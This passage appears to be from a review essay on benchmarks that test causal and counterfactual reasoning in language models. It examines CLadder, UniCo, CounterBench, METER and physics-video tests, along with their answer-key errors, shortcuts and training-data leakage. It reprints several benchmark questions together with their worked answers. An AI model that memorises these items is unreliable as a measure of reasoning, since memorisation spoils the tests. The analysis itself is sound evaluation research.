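CLadder starts with a causal graph and a story that names its variables. It draws a probability for each variable given its direct causes, picks one of ten query types, calculates the yes-or-no answer, and fills in sentence templates.

In the hospital example, the program would write that severity directly affects treatment and recovery, and that treatment directly affects recovery. It would list the percentages and might then ask whether treating patients will increase the chance of recovery. The effect is +0.10, so the answer is yes. For another query type, it might ask whether a patient is more likely than not to recover. Half the patients receive treatment, so the overall recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60, and the answer is yes.

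Some CLadder questions use nonsense words so that prior knowledge cannot help. In one that Dai and colleagues reprint, zuph directly affects wibl and uvzi, and wibl directly affects uvzi. Zuph is present in 52% of cases. Uvzi occurs in 58% of the cases with zuph and 23% of those without it. The question is whether uvzi is more likely than not. The two percentages for uvzi already include wibl's influence, so wibl can be ignored. The overall rate of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, so the correct answer is no, but CLadder's answer key incorrectly lists "yes".

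In a sample of 50 CLadder questions, Dai and colleagues found one wrong answer, five ambiguous questions and two that lacked necessary information. Their count may be slightly too high. In one question they class as unanswerable, jyka affects kwox only through yupt, and kwox occurs in 3% of cases both with and without jyka. The task is to say whether jyka increases kwox through yupt, and they object that the question gives no figures for yupt. But because yupt is the only route, the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is zero to the nearest percentage point, so the official answer of "no" looks right.

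Clarke and colleagues retested two 2023 models on newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%, while guessing would get about 50%. Scores rose slowly in later models until they began to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.5, an April 2026 OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, scores 81.4% when it answers immediately and 94.7% with reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol also exceed 90% with reasoning.

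### What a simple classifier can do

To find out how much of this success requires causal reasoning, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Its inputs were features a short script can extract from the text: the length of the question, whether it contained phrases such as "more likely" or "case by case", the first, second and last percentages, which of these was larger, and their products. The forest answered 87% of the questions correctly.

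| Query type | What it asks | Random forest | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Is the outcome more likely than not? | 94% | 63% | 99% |
| Correlation | Is the outcome more common where the cause is present? | 90% | 63% | 94% |
| Explaining away | Among cases with a shared effect, does one cause make the other less likely? | 92% | 73% | 98% |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation among such selected cases mean that one affects the other? | 100% | 63% | 95% |
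| Average treatment effect | Will the action raise the chance of the outcome? | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Backdoor adjustment | Should one compare everybody, or group by group? | 62% | 38% | 92% |
| Effect on the treated | Would those who got the treatment have done worse without it? | 99% | 74% | 89% |
| Natural direct effect | Does the action work apart from its effect on a go-between variable? | 81% | 70% | 90% |
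| Natural indirect effect | Does it work through the go-between? | 82% | 64% | 93% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would this have happened anyway? | 49% | 67% | 94% |

The forest succeeds because the generated questions follow patterns. Many questions about average effects give the rate of the outcome without the action and then the rate with it. Anyone who compares the two rates and checks whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" will get nearly all of them right. For collider questions, the answer doesn't depend on the numbers. It is always no to "does X affect Y" and always yes to "does X not affect Y".

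Language models can learn such regularities too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably not seen CLadder in training and initially scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 published CLadder questions, all four exceeded 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000, all exceeded 94%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. They take this as a sign of superficial learning, since they would expect models of such different sizes to learn reasoning at different speeds.

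They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answer from reliably right to reliably wrong. They also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%.

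Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. They argue convincingly that a high CLadder score does not prove causal reasoning. Their evidence that leaked patterns produced the high scores is weaker, because some of their results would also appear if the questions were easier than they look.

### Causally naive questions

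Dai and colleagues call a question causally naive if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's causal hierarchy answers it. For example, if a hospital assigned treatment by coin toss, the effect of treatment would be the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. Dai and colleagues found many such questions while building UniCo, a generator that covers 18 query types, six at each of the hierarchy's three levels.

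A question about an intervention counts as naive if deleting every arrow that leads out of the treatment leaves no path that could make treatment and outcome correlated. In the hospital example, severity still connects the two, so the question is not naive. It would be naive if a coin toss decided who got the treatment, because nothing would then connect them.

A counterfactual question is naive if the treatment could not have affected anything that was observed. An example is "This patient's case is severe; would she recover if treated?", whose answer is the recovery rate of treated severe patients, 40%. The question about the untreated man who failed to recover is not naive, because his failure to recover is evidence about his hidden noise.

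Before filtering, 57.9% of all questions were naive. The share was above 95% for questions about direct and indirect effects, and zero for questions about the probability that a treatment would have saved someone who went without it. Dai and colleagues then measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did on naive questions and on the rest.

| Query type | Share naive before filtering | Accuracy on naive questions | Accuracy on the rest |
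|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 73.5% | 48.6% | 17.8% |
| Effect within a subgroup | 82.3% | 32.8% | 7.3% |
| Effect of two actions together | 56.2% | 56.3% | 15.7% |
| Counterfactual probability | 35.6% | 44.0% | 12.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 73.5% | 46.5% | 6.0% |

The model loses most of its accuracy on questions that a plain difference can't answer correctly. Dai and colleagues rejected many of the questions that it can, reducing their share to 37.9%, although the share stayed near 90% for direct and indirect effects. For some query types, their rule identifies only the clear cases, so the true shares may be higher.

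Naive questions are a simple explanation for why deleting the graph made so little difference. A reader who sees two recovery rates and no graph will probably assume that nothing confounds them, and will be right whenever the question is naive. The remaining text also gives hints, such as separate recovery rates for severe and mild patients, from which a competent statistician will guess that severity needs adjusting for. The deletion therefore shows that CLadder questions rarely depend on the graph, since a model that could use the graph well would also have lost only a few points.

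The yes-or-no format also hides errors. In one UniCo question, a research aircraft carries an extra sensor on 12.9% of its flights. The sensor affects both whether the crew deploys a dust collector and whether the flight returns useful data.

| | Useful data without the sensor | Useful data with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Collector not deployed | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Collector deployed | 56.4% | 72.8% |

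To find the effect of deploying the collector, we weight both rows by how often the aircraft carries the sensor:

- deployed: 0.871 × 0.564 + 0.129 × 0.728 = 0.585
- not deployed: 0.871 × 0.716 + 0.129 × 0.633 = 0.705

The correct effect is −0.120, but Qwen3-8B answered +0.108. Using the other figures in the question to compare flights that happened to deploy the collector with those that did not gives −0.081. This is wrong by a third but has the right sign, so it would pass a test of only whether deployment lowers the chance of useful data. Thirteen of UniCo's 18 query types require a number, which exposes such errors and makes lucky guesses rare.

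The table below gives the accuracy of models without UniCo training on those 13 numerical types, averaged with equal weight within each level.

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58% | 52% | 39% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 46% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 25% | 17% |

All four models do worse at each higher level, but some of the difficulty is arithmetic. GPT-5.4-mini computed average treatment effects correctly 58% of the time and the plain observed difference between two groups only 39% of the time, although the observed difference belongs to the lowest level. When there is a confounder, the observed difference takes more steps to compute than the treatment effect, because the model must first work out how common the confounder is in each group. Accuracy also depends on how the questions are written. Qwen3-8B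 answered 35.4% correctly when they were in mathematical notation, 19.8% when they were stories and 16.1% when they were Python programs.

These models are small or ran without extended reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems could do in late 2026. Models that Dai and colleagues trained on UniCo's questions did much better.

### Leaked patterns or real calculation?

Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50% once they removed numbers that the calculation needs, but a guesser can sometimes do better by using the numbers that remain. Suppose a question gives two recovery rates, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and asks whether the second is higher. Without the first rate, a guesser who answers "yes" whenever the second is above 50% will be right 75% of the time.

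The same applies to the question about uvzi. Without the 52%, we still know that the overall rate lies between 23% and 58%, so "no" is the better guess. If both bounds had been below 50%, the answer would have been certain.

Deleting every number removes these clues but leaves others. Deterministic counterfactuals, collider questions and backdoor questions don't need numbers, and they make up 15% of the set. If the averages include them, a model that answered them all correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The stories were also about everyday things, so a model could guess the direction of an effect from general knowledge. A model could do all of this without the formal reasoning that CLadder is meant to test and without having seen leaked questions.

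Some of the scores are hard to explain by leaked patterns. The collider rule is the simplest pattern in the generator, and the forest learned it perfectly. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 gets only 59% of the collider questions right and GPT-5.6 Sol 70%. If these models had learned the generator's patterns, they would presumably have done best on this type. Only GPT-5.5, at 95%, fits that explanation. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest is at chance, so its features contain no usable shortcut, yet the three models score between 89% and 94%.

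Models also don't need exposure to CLadder to do well on its questions about average treatment effects, because comparing two numbers is an obvious thing to try. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates CLadder's publication, got 98.5% of them right. The four open models that Clarke and colleagues chose because they had probably not seen CLadder got between 80% and 97%.

Clarke and colleagues may also have underestimated those open models on the other types. In their run, Olmo-3-7B scored 55.3% on CLadder and Olmo-3.1-32B scored 63.9%. Dai and colleagues report higher scores for the same two models on CLadder's published questions, 74.2% and 78.0%, probably because they let the models write out their working. Clarke and colleagues found that the published and newly generated questions were equally hard for GPT-5.5. Switching on reasoning also raises the scores of the three OpenAI models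 by 9 to 15 points. Exposure alone cannot explain that gain, because reasoning does not change what a model saw in training.

Still, the questions may well have leaked into models' training data. People have copied CLadder's 41,748 published example questions into many public repositories, and Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without any prompting. The generator can also run out of distinct questions. When Clarke and colleagues asked it for 1,200 of each type, it could produce only 960 distinct deterministic counterfactuals, 432 collider questions and 74 backdoor questions. A newly generated test will therefore probably repeat many published questions of these types, which a model could have memorised. Memorisation alone would explain the high scores on deterministic counterfactuals.

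The sensitivity to single words is harder to interpret. Clarke and colleagues ran the word-deletion experiment on marginal questions like the one about uvzi, asking each version 100 times. Baseline accuracy was 100% on one question and 8% on a nearly identical one, a gap that no sound method of calculation would produce. But these results appear to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. It gets 75% of marginal questions right without reasoning and 99% with it, so the erratic behaviour may be limited to answers given without reasoning.

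Earlier checks had made CLadder look sound. Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words and saw almost no change in performance. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 tests from single words, pairs of adjacent words and measures of readability. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, CLadder was among the tests least vulnerable to such shortcuts.

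These findings do not really conflict with the forest's 87%. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted words, whereas the forest's features also included which percentage was larger and the products of several pairs. Comparing the percentages is the correct calculation for a naive question, so calling all the forest's features superficial is a little misleading. Replacing nouns with nonsense words would not affect that comparison either.

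To prevent leakage, Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and its questions private, as the organisers of the 2016 causal inference competition did with their formulas. If the questions are public, they want researchers to report the score of a simple classifier trained on them. On CLadder, such a classifier scores 87%, which makes GPT-5.5's 94.7% look much less impressive. UniCo's questions are public too, so they will become less informative as new models train on them.

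### Why the scores did not carry over to CounterBench

The near-chance results on CounterBench seem to be the best evidence that the models learned something specific to CLadder. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 questions about chains of invented events, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". In one of them, an event called Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee.

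Without Nuv there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, which leads through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd to Wrox, so the answer is yes. Even if Druk occurred for some other reason, it would cause Zimb directly and the answer would still be yes. Chen and colleagues print a sample reply in which a model overlooked that Plog depends on the absence of Druk, concluded that nothing in the chain would happen, and answered no.

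Other questions are less clear. In one that Dai and colleagues criticise, Blaf causes Ziklo, and either Blaf or Ziklo causes Trune. Trune causes Vork, which causes Lumbo. The question is whether Lumbo would occur "if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo", given that Trune happened.

The official answer is yes, on the assumption that an event happens if and only if one of its listed causes does. Trune then implies that Blaf occurred, and Blaf would have caused Trune even without Ziklo. But a reader who thinks that Ziklo might sometimes occur on its own cannot infer that Blaf occurred, and so cannot answer. The introduction to the questions helps by ruling out "unmentioned factors", but it does not explain what "causes" means.

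Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. The later version of *CounterBench*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, shows how much the prompt matters. Besides a standard prompt, Chen and colleagues tried three others:

- Solver has the model pass the problem to an external causal inference tool.
- CausalCoT, which Jin and colleagues designed for CLadder, tells the model to extract the graph, classify the question and derive the answer in steps.
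- CoIn, their own method, walks the model through abduction, intervention and prediction, then has it check its work.

| Model | Standard | Solver | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 49.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 52.8% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 51.8% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 51.4% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4% | 50.3% | 64.8% | 83.9% |
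| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8% | 48.3% | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3 (Babbage-002) | 49.6% | 47.9% | 9.8% | 45.8% |

Chen and colleagues write that most models perform about as well as random guessing and that CausalCoT brings little or no improvement. The table supports the first statement only for the standard prompt and Solver. CausalCoT improved seven of the ten models, three of them by more than 20 points. Babbage-002 scored 9.8% because it mostly produced text that was neither yes nor no.

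GPT-4o, a model from 2024, therefore scores 89.4% on questions where Clarke and colleagues found GPT-5.5 at chance. Limited reasoning cannot fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning switched on. A more important reason may be that the questions don't define "causes". CoIn's prompt effectively supplies the missing convention through worked examples and instructions to express each relation with AND, OR or NOT and to treat unmentioned events as absent.

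Some models also give the same answer regardless of the question. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o mini did this throughout four of the five categories and so scored exactly 50%. If the newer models read "causes" loosely and keep answering "no", they would also score near 50%, however well they reason.

People also needed to learn the convention. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, but only after studying practice examples and reasoning guidelines and discussing them with each other. Their score shows that the questions are answerable once someone has explained the rules. It would have been useful to know how they scored before this preparation.

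Two other results fit poorly with the idea that CLadder teaches only its own patterns. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models rose from about 50% on CounterBench to between 59% and 72%, so some of what they learned carried over. Olmo-3.1-32B scored 50.4% before this training in Clarke and colleagues' tests, but 68.3% in Dai and colleagues' tests, also without the training.

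Clarke and colleagues also report that their random forest transferred to CounterBench and scored 79.1%, more than any language model they tested. This is puzzling because CounterBench consists entirely of deterministic counterfactuals, the one CLadder question type on which the forest did no better than chance. The score would be easier to understand if the forest had learned from CounterBench's answers.

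### Causal parrots

A model could also answer causal questions by recalling causal facts. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models do this when they succeed. They start from the theorem, described earlier, that data from a lower level almost never determine the answers at a higher one. A model trained only on text has made no interventions of its own, but it can learn what interventions do from causal facts stated in the text. Similarly, a person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia.

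To describe this formally, Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about other models, such as "altitude affects temperature." These facts are correlated in text, and a language model can learn the correlations like any others. On this view, language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly because they repeat true statements, and sometimes incorrectly because the internet also contains false ones. Zečević and colleagues compare such a model to a parrot and reserve the word "understanding" for learning from the measurements.

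One reply uses the definition in their own paper, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it can produce the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. By this definition, a model that repeats the right facts about altitude from an encyclopedia is causal about altitude. People also learn most causal facts by reading, and few have measured for themselves how temperature changes with altitude.

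A more practical reply is that a model cannot recite remembered facts about a newly invented world, such as the effect of zuph on uvzi. The question supplies the causal assumptions, so the theorem does not prevent a model from calculating the answer. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense questions and 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense, compared with 94.2% on the "easy" set. A model that relied on remembered facts should have done worse on both. These published questions may have leaked, but then the model would be repeating test answers rather than the facts about the world that concern Zečević and colleagues.

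Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tried to prevent models from using remembered facts to answer questions about realistic texts. They took pairs of causes and effects from existing collections of annotated passages and showed each pair, without its passage, to three advanced models. They kept a pair only if all three models found no inherent causal link. Each of the 4,145 remaining passages comes with three multiple-choice questions. One asks for a cause or effect that the passage describes, one asks what a new action would do, and one asks what would have happened if something had been different.

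Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about causes and effects, 82% of those about actions and 72% of those about counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro scored within a percentage point of GPT-5 on each type. Both models can evidently find causal relations they had not memorised.

The lower scores at the higher levels are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they would be on CLadder, whose answers are computed from a causal model. Here, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, and human annotators checked and edited them. When GPT-5's answer to a counterfactual question is marked wrong, the model may have reasoned badly or reached a different but defensible view of what would have happened.

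## Programs and physics engines as test worlds

Anyone can run a program and see what it returns, so its answers are less open to dispute than an answer key that a person wrote, such as METER's. A program is also effectively a structural causal model, with its lines as the equations and its external inputs as the noise. To pose a counterfactual question, a tester shows a language model the code and the result of one run, hides one input, and asks what that run would have returned if another input had been different.

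### A program with a secret input

One program that Vashishtha and colleagues print takes a visible number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- if x is above 15 and r is below 5, it returns x + r;
- if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x;
- if x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose that a run with x = 20 returned 24. What would it have returned with x = 10?

| Hidden r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
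|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with x = 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Result with x = 10 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The first step, abduction, works backwards from the observed run to r = 4, the only value that gives 24. The second, intervention, changes x to 10 and keeps r at 4. The third, prediction, runs the program again, which gives 4 − 10 = −6.

Without the observed run, the answer could be anything from −8 to −2. A model that changes x but picks a new r at random simulates a possible run instead of the observed one, and will get −6 only one time in seven. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of the same error in simulators generally.

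Sometimes the observed run fits several values of r. If this program returned only the remainder after division by 10, a run with x = 20 that returned 0 would fit r = 5, 6, 7 or 8. Had x been 10, the program could have returned 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the correct answer is the whole set. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore report two scores: exact match, which requires the complete set, and F1, which gives partial credit. A model that answered only "5" would score 0 on exact match and 0.4 on F1.

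### What hiding the input did to accuracy

Their test pairs each counterfactual question with a version that gives the value of r, which makes that version a question only about an intervention. The prompts included an instruction to reason without running the code.

Models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40 percentage points less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on their twins. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of program. The table gives exact-match scores on the counterfactual version.

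| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with if-else branches | 26% | 61% | 76% |
| Longer, with nested branches | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| Three hidden inputs | 42% | 59% | 42% |
| "While" loops | 4% | 47% | 74% |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models are nearly perfect on the interventional versions of the problems but answer fewer than half of the counterfactual questions correctly. o4-mini falls below half only on programs with three hidden inputs. On the longer branching programs, its score can have dropped by at most ten points.

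They also wrote word problems with the same structure. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with 14% off and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88, and the question is what eleven would cost. The discounted trays account for $350.88, so the fee is 50 cents a tray and eleven trays would cost $648.78. GPT-4o's accuracy on such problems fell from 93% with the hidden amount given to 69% without it.

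Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to abduction. They found three patterns in the models' written reasoning: trying every possible value of the hidden input, assuming an arbitrary value because the problem looked too complex, and splitting the problem into unnecessary cases. They had o4-mini grade the reasoning from 1 to 5, with separate scores for planning and accurate calculation. Larger versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not plan better.

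The planning grade is questionable, because the rubric gives the lowest mark to a solution that starts by trying every value. With seven possible values, that is a good way to do abduction, and it produced r = 4 in the table above. It becomes impractical by hand when the program is long. In one of the printed problems, a loop runs x times and the program returns 36 for x = 10, so checking a single candidate for the hidden number takes ten passes through the loop. The hidden number is 9, and the answer for x = 8 is 23.

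Both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 date from spring 2025 and are now several generations old. Current models would probably do well on most of these programs, since o4-mini already scored 90% on one type. The more recent evidence comes from related tests that use grids and videos.

### "Counterfactual" tests with nothing to infer

Vashishtha and colleagues also argue that many tests described as counterfactual need no abduction. Their main example is a 2024 study by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had to add numbers in base 9. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, and in base 9 it is 100. Changing the base alters a rule, but there is no earlier event whose hidden circumstances the model must infer.

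*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, a later study by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), includes the same arithmetic task among its 11 datasets. They say counterfactual reasoning begins with inferring hidden variables, but their formula omits this step. They illustrate the formula with a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, the formula gives nine hours of study and a score of 85. It calculates both numbers from tutoring and family income alone, so it would also assign 85 to a low-income student who had scored 95 without a tutor. A proper counterfactual would use the 95 as evidence about that student.

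The charge is partly a dispute about words. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they list were about robustness or bias and were not meant to test counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Their charge is also too sweeping because it includes CounterBench. The official answer to the question about Ziklo and Trune requires abduction, since it depends on inferring from Trune that Blaf had occurred.

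*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with *Executable Counterfactuals*, is open to the same objection. It converts questions from existing tests into code, alters the code, runs it to get the new answer, and has GPT-4o describe the alteration in English. In one of the original questions, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The mildest alterations replace the numbers or add an irrelevant detail. A harder kind keeps the original question and appends an assumption that contradicts it, for example that she bakes with 6 eggs, which reduces her earnings to $14. Xu and colleagues call this a counterfactual, but it only replaces a number stated in the question, so there is nothing hidden to infer.

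Their results are still informative about memorisation. Their main comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, most of which got about 95% of the original mathematics questions right. Nearly all the models lost about ten points when only the numbers changed, although awkward numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. Appended assumptions lowered scores by more. Models did worse on three-step questions with appended assumptions than on original questions that took seven calculation steps, so the extra length was not the main problem. When Xu and colleagues applied the method to CLadder, the appended assumptions lowered accuracy by about 20%.

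Most models improved when the prompt included worked examples of original and altered questions side by side. The same prompts also gave the answer to the original version of the question being tested, so it is hard to tell whether the models improved because the examples made the format familiar.

### Grid puzzles drawn from causal models

CausalARC avoids familiar questions by using abstract puzzles. It extends ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers write each puzzle's causal model in Python, so they can sample ordinary pairs from it or compute a counterfactual output by changing some cells of an input while holding the background noise fixed.

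Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli (2026), in *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, used these puzzles to compare two ways of answering. In one task, the model had to predict the counterfactual grid directly. In another, it had to write a program that turned inputs into outputs, which the researchers then ran. In a third, it had to give the logical rule connecting the cells. No model did best on every task. Grok 4 and Amazon's Nova were better at predicting grids than at writing programs, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were better at writing programs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced poor programs, including some it had not been asked to write.

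Maasch and colleagues also tested whether including counterfactual pairs among the examples helps. On the grid-prediction task, 11 of 17 models did at least as well with the pairs as without them. This is weak evidence because ties count as successes, so more than half of the models would pass even if the pairs made no difference. The test was also small, with ten prompts for each of six puzzles. The main difficulty in CausalARC seems to be discovering the rule, since the input grid is fully visible and the rule contains no randomness.

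### Videos and rooms from a physics engine

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move and collide. It lets testers ask what-if questions about everyday scenes and still compute the answers. No such engine exists for broader questions, so *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which poses open-ended questions from many fields, has graders score the replies against a rubric. A high score therefore means that the graders found an answer convincing.

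According to the review *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), the CLEVRER dataset founded this kind of test. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) used the Bullet engine to make 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding across a table and colliding. Some questions ask what is in the video, what caused an event or what will happen next. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without a particular object. Something that object would have knocked aside may now travel on and hit something else, so deleting the missing object's collisions from the record is not enough. The viewer has to infer speeds and other physical properties from the video, which is abduction, and then imagine the scene playing out without the object.

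Each counterfactual question lists up to four events, and an answer counts as correct only if all of them are marked correctly. The best existing system Yi and colleagues tried got 25% of the questions right, compared with 10% for guessing.

*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,000 of the videos. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 77% of the questions about causes, 86% of those about the future and 51% of the counterfactuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%, 62% and 25%. GPT-5.5 saw only eight still frames from each video, so it may have missed some collisions, but this limit applied to all three kinds of question and does not explain why the counterfactuals were so much harder.

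*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses furniture and household objects. A model is given one picture of a simulated room and a description of how an object will move, then must answer a question such as whether something else will still be visible. The simulator carries out the move, and fixed rules compute the correct answer from the resulting positions. A second set of questions covers real tabletops, with correct answers drawn from robot videos and software that estimates depth.

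| | Guessing | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms | 36% | 64% | 60% |
| Real tabletops | 38% | 77% | 90% |

The lower scores in the simulated rooms may be due more to the questions than to the physics. When asked to name the three objects closest to the moved one, people were right 25% of the time in the rooms and 87% on the tabletops. A simulator records every distance exactly, so an answer can count as wrong because of a difference too small to see in the picture.

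Liu and colleagues also asked the tabletop questions about a picture taken after the move, so the model didn't have to imagine the result. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 3.1 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 5.0, so most of their remaining errors come from misreading the layout. These questions are about interventions, despite the word "counterfactual" in the paper's title, because nothing has happened yet in the original picture that could have gone differently.

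### Does running code remove the difficulty?

If a model could run code, the program with the hidden r would pose no difficulty. The model could write a short loop that tries all seven values, keeps the one that returns 24, and reruns the program with x = 10. Even with three hidden inputs of 100 possible values each, a computer could quickly check all million combinations. But this approach requires the program, which the test provides and which someone starting from a video would have to write first.

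PhysMind, Yang and colleagues' system, reconstructs CLEVRER videos as physical simulations. Vision software finds and tracks the objects, and the system then looks for the speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses that best reproduce their motion. To answer a counterfactual question, it deletes an object from the reconstructed scene and reruns the simulation. PhysMind uses Gemini 3 Flash, which on its own answered 17% of the counterfactual questions correctly. With the reconstruction, PhysMind answered 71% correctly, well above GPT-5.5's score.

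The gain came from rerunning the scene in simulation. On a sample of 100 videos, accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 72% to 16% when Gemini received the objects' measured paths but could not run the simulation. Accuracy on questions about the future hardly changed, presumably because a model can extend a path it has already seen.

Yang and colleagues then traced each of the system's 117 errors on this sample to its earliest visible cause. In 92% of cases, the software had reconstructed the world incorrectly by merging two objects, mistiming a collision, or measuring a path slightly wrong. Errors were uncommon when the reconstruction was sound. Because code carried out the intervention and the prediction, the remaining difficulty was mostly in perception and abduction.

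A second system from the same group can revise its simulation when the simulated motion does not match the video. For example, if an object visibly deforms, it can replace a rigid body with a soft one. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on CLEVRER and on ContPhy, a set of videos with materials such as fluids and cloth. The table shows how accuracy on all types of question rose as they gave Gemini 3 Flash more to work with.

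| What the model had | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35% | 47% |
| Video and measured positions | 42% | 51% |
| A simulation built once | 75% | 59% |
| A simulation it could revise | 82% | 68% |

The quality of the abduction mattered as much as having a simulator. The full system searches for physical parameters by trying many sets, keeping those that fit best and sampling new ones near them. When Zeng and colleagues replaced this search with random guesses, using the same number of simulations, accuracy on CLEVRER fell from 83% to 43%.

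The advantage of simulation was also smaller where the physics was more complicated. On ContPhy's counterfactual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 69% without a simulator and the full system scored 63%. The two used different language models, so this does not show that simulation hurts, but a good model without a simulator can evidently beat a weaker one with it. On Physion++, where the viewer must infer properties such as mass and friction to predict whether two objects will touch, PhysMind scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

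A model can answer less accurately when it simulates an outcome poorly than when it doesn't simulate it at all. Liu and colleagues tested PSI-0.6, a model that can draw the expected result of a move. After training on *FlowBench*, it got 73% of questions about simulated rooms right when it answered directly, but only 51% when it first drew the outcome, because the drawings lost details that the questions depended on. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested generated video in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on counterfactual questions about fluids by 10 points over reasoning in words. But reasoning in words was 27 points better on questions about a bouncing ball's properties, because these have to be read from the original video and a generated one adds no evidence about them.

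Even a perfect reconstruction of a video may not settle a counterfactual question. Suppose that removing a cube would let two balls collide, and that no chain of collisions links those balls in the original video. The result depends on which ball is heavier, but the video contains no evidence of this. Collisions reveal only the relative masses of the objects involved, and under the usual law of friction, light and heavy objects slow down at the same rate. PhysMind fills in the missing masses using general knowledge and values from objects that look similar. The effect of removing the cube is not identifiable from the video, but the answer key still contains a definite answer because the physics engine had to give each ball a mass.

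## Theorems and training experiments on learning to reason about interventions

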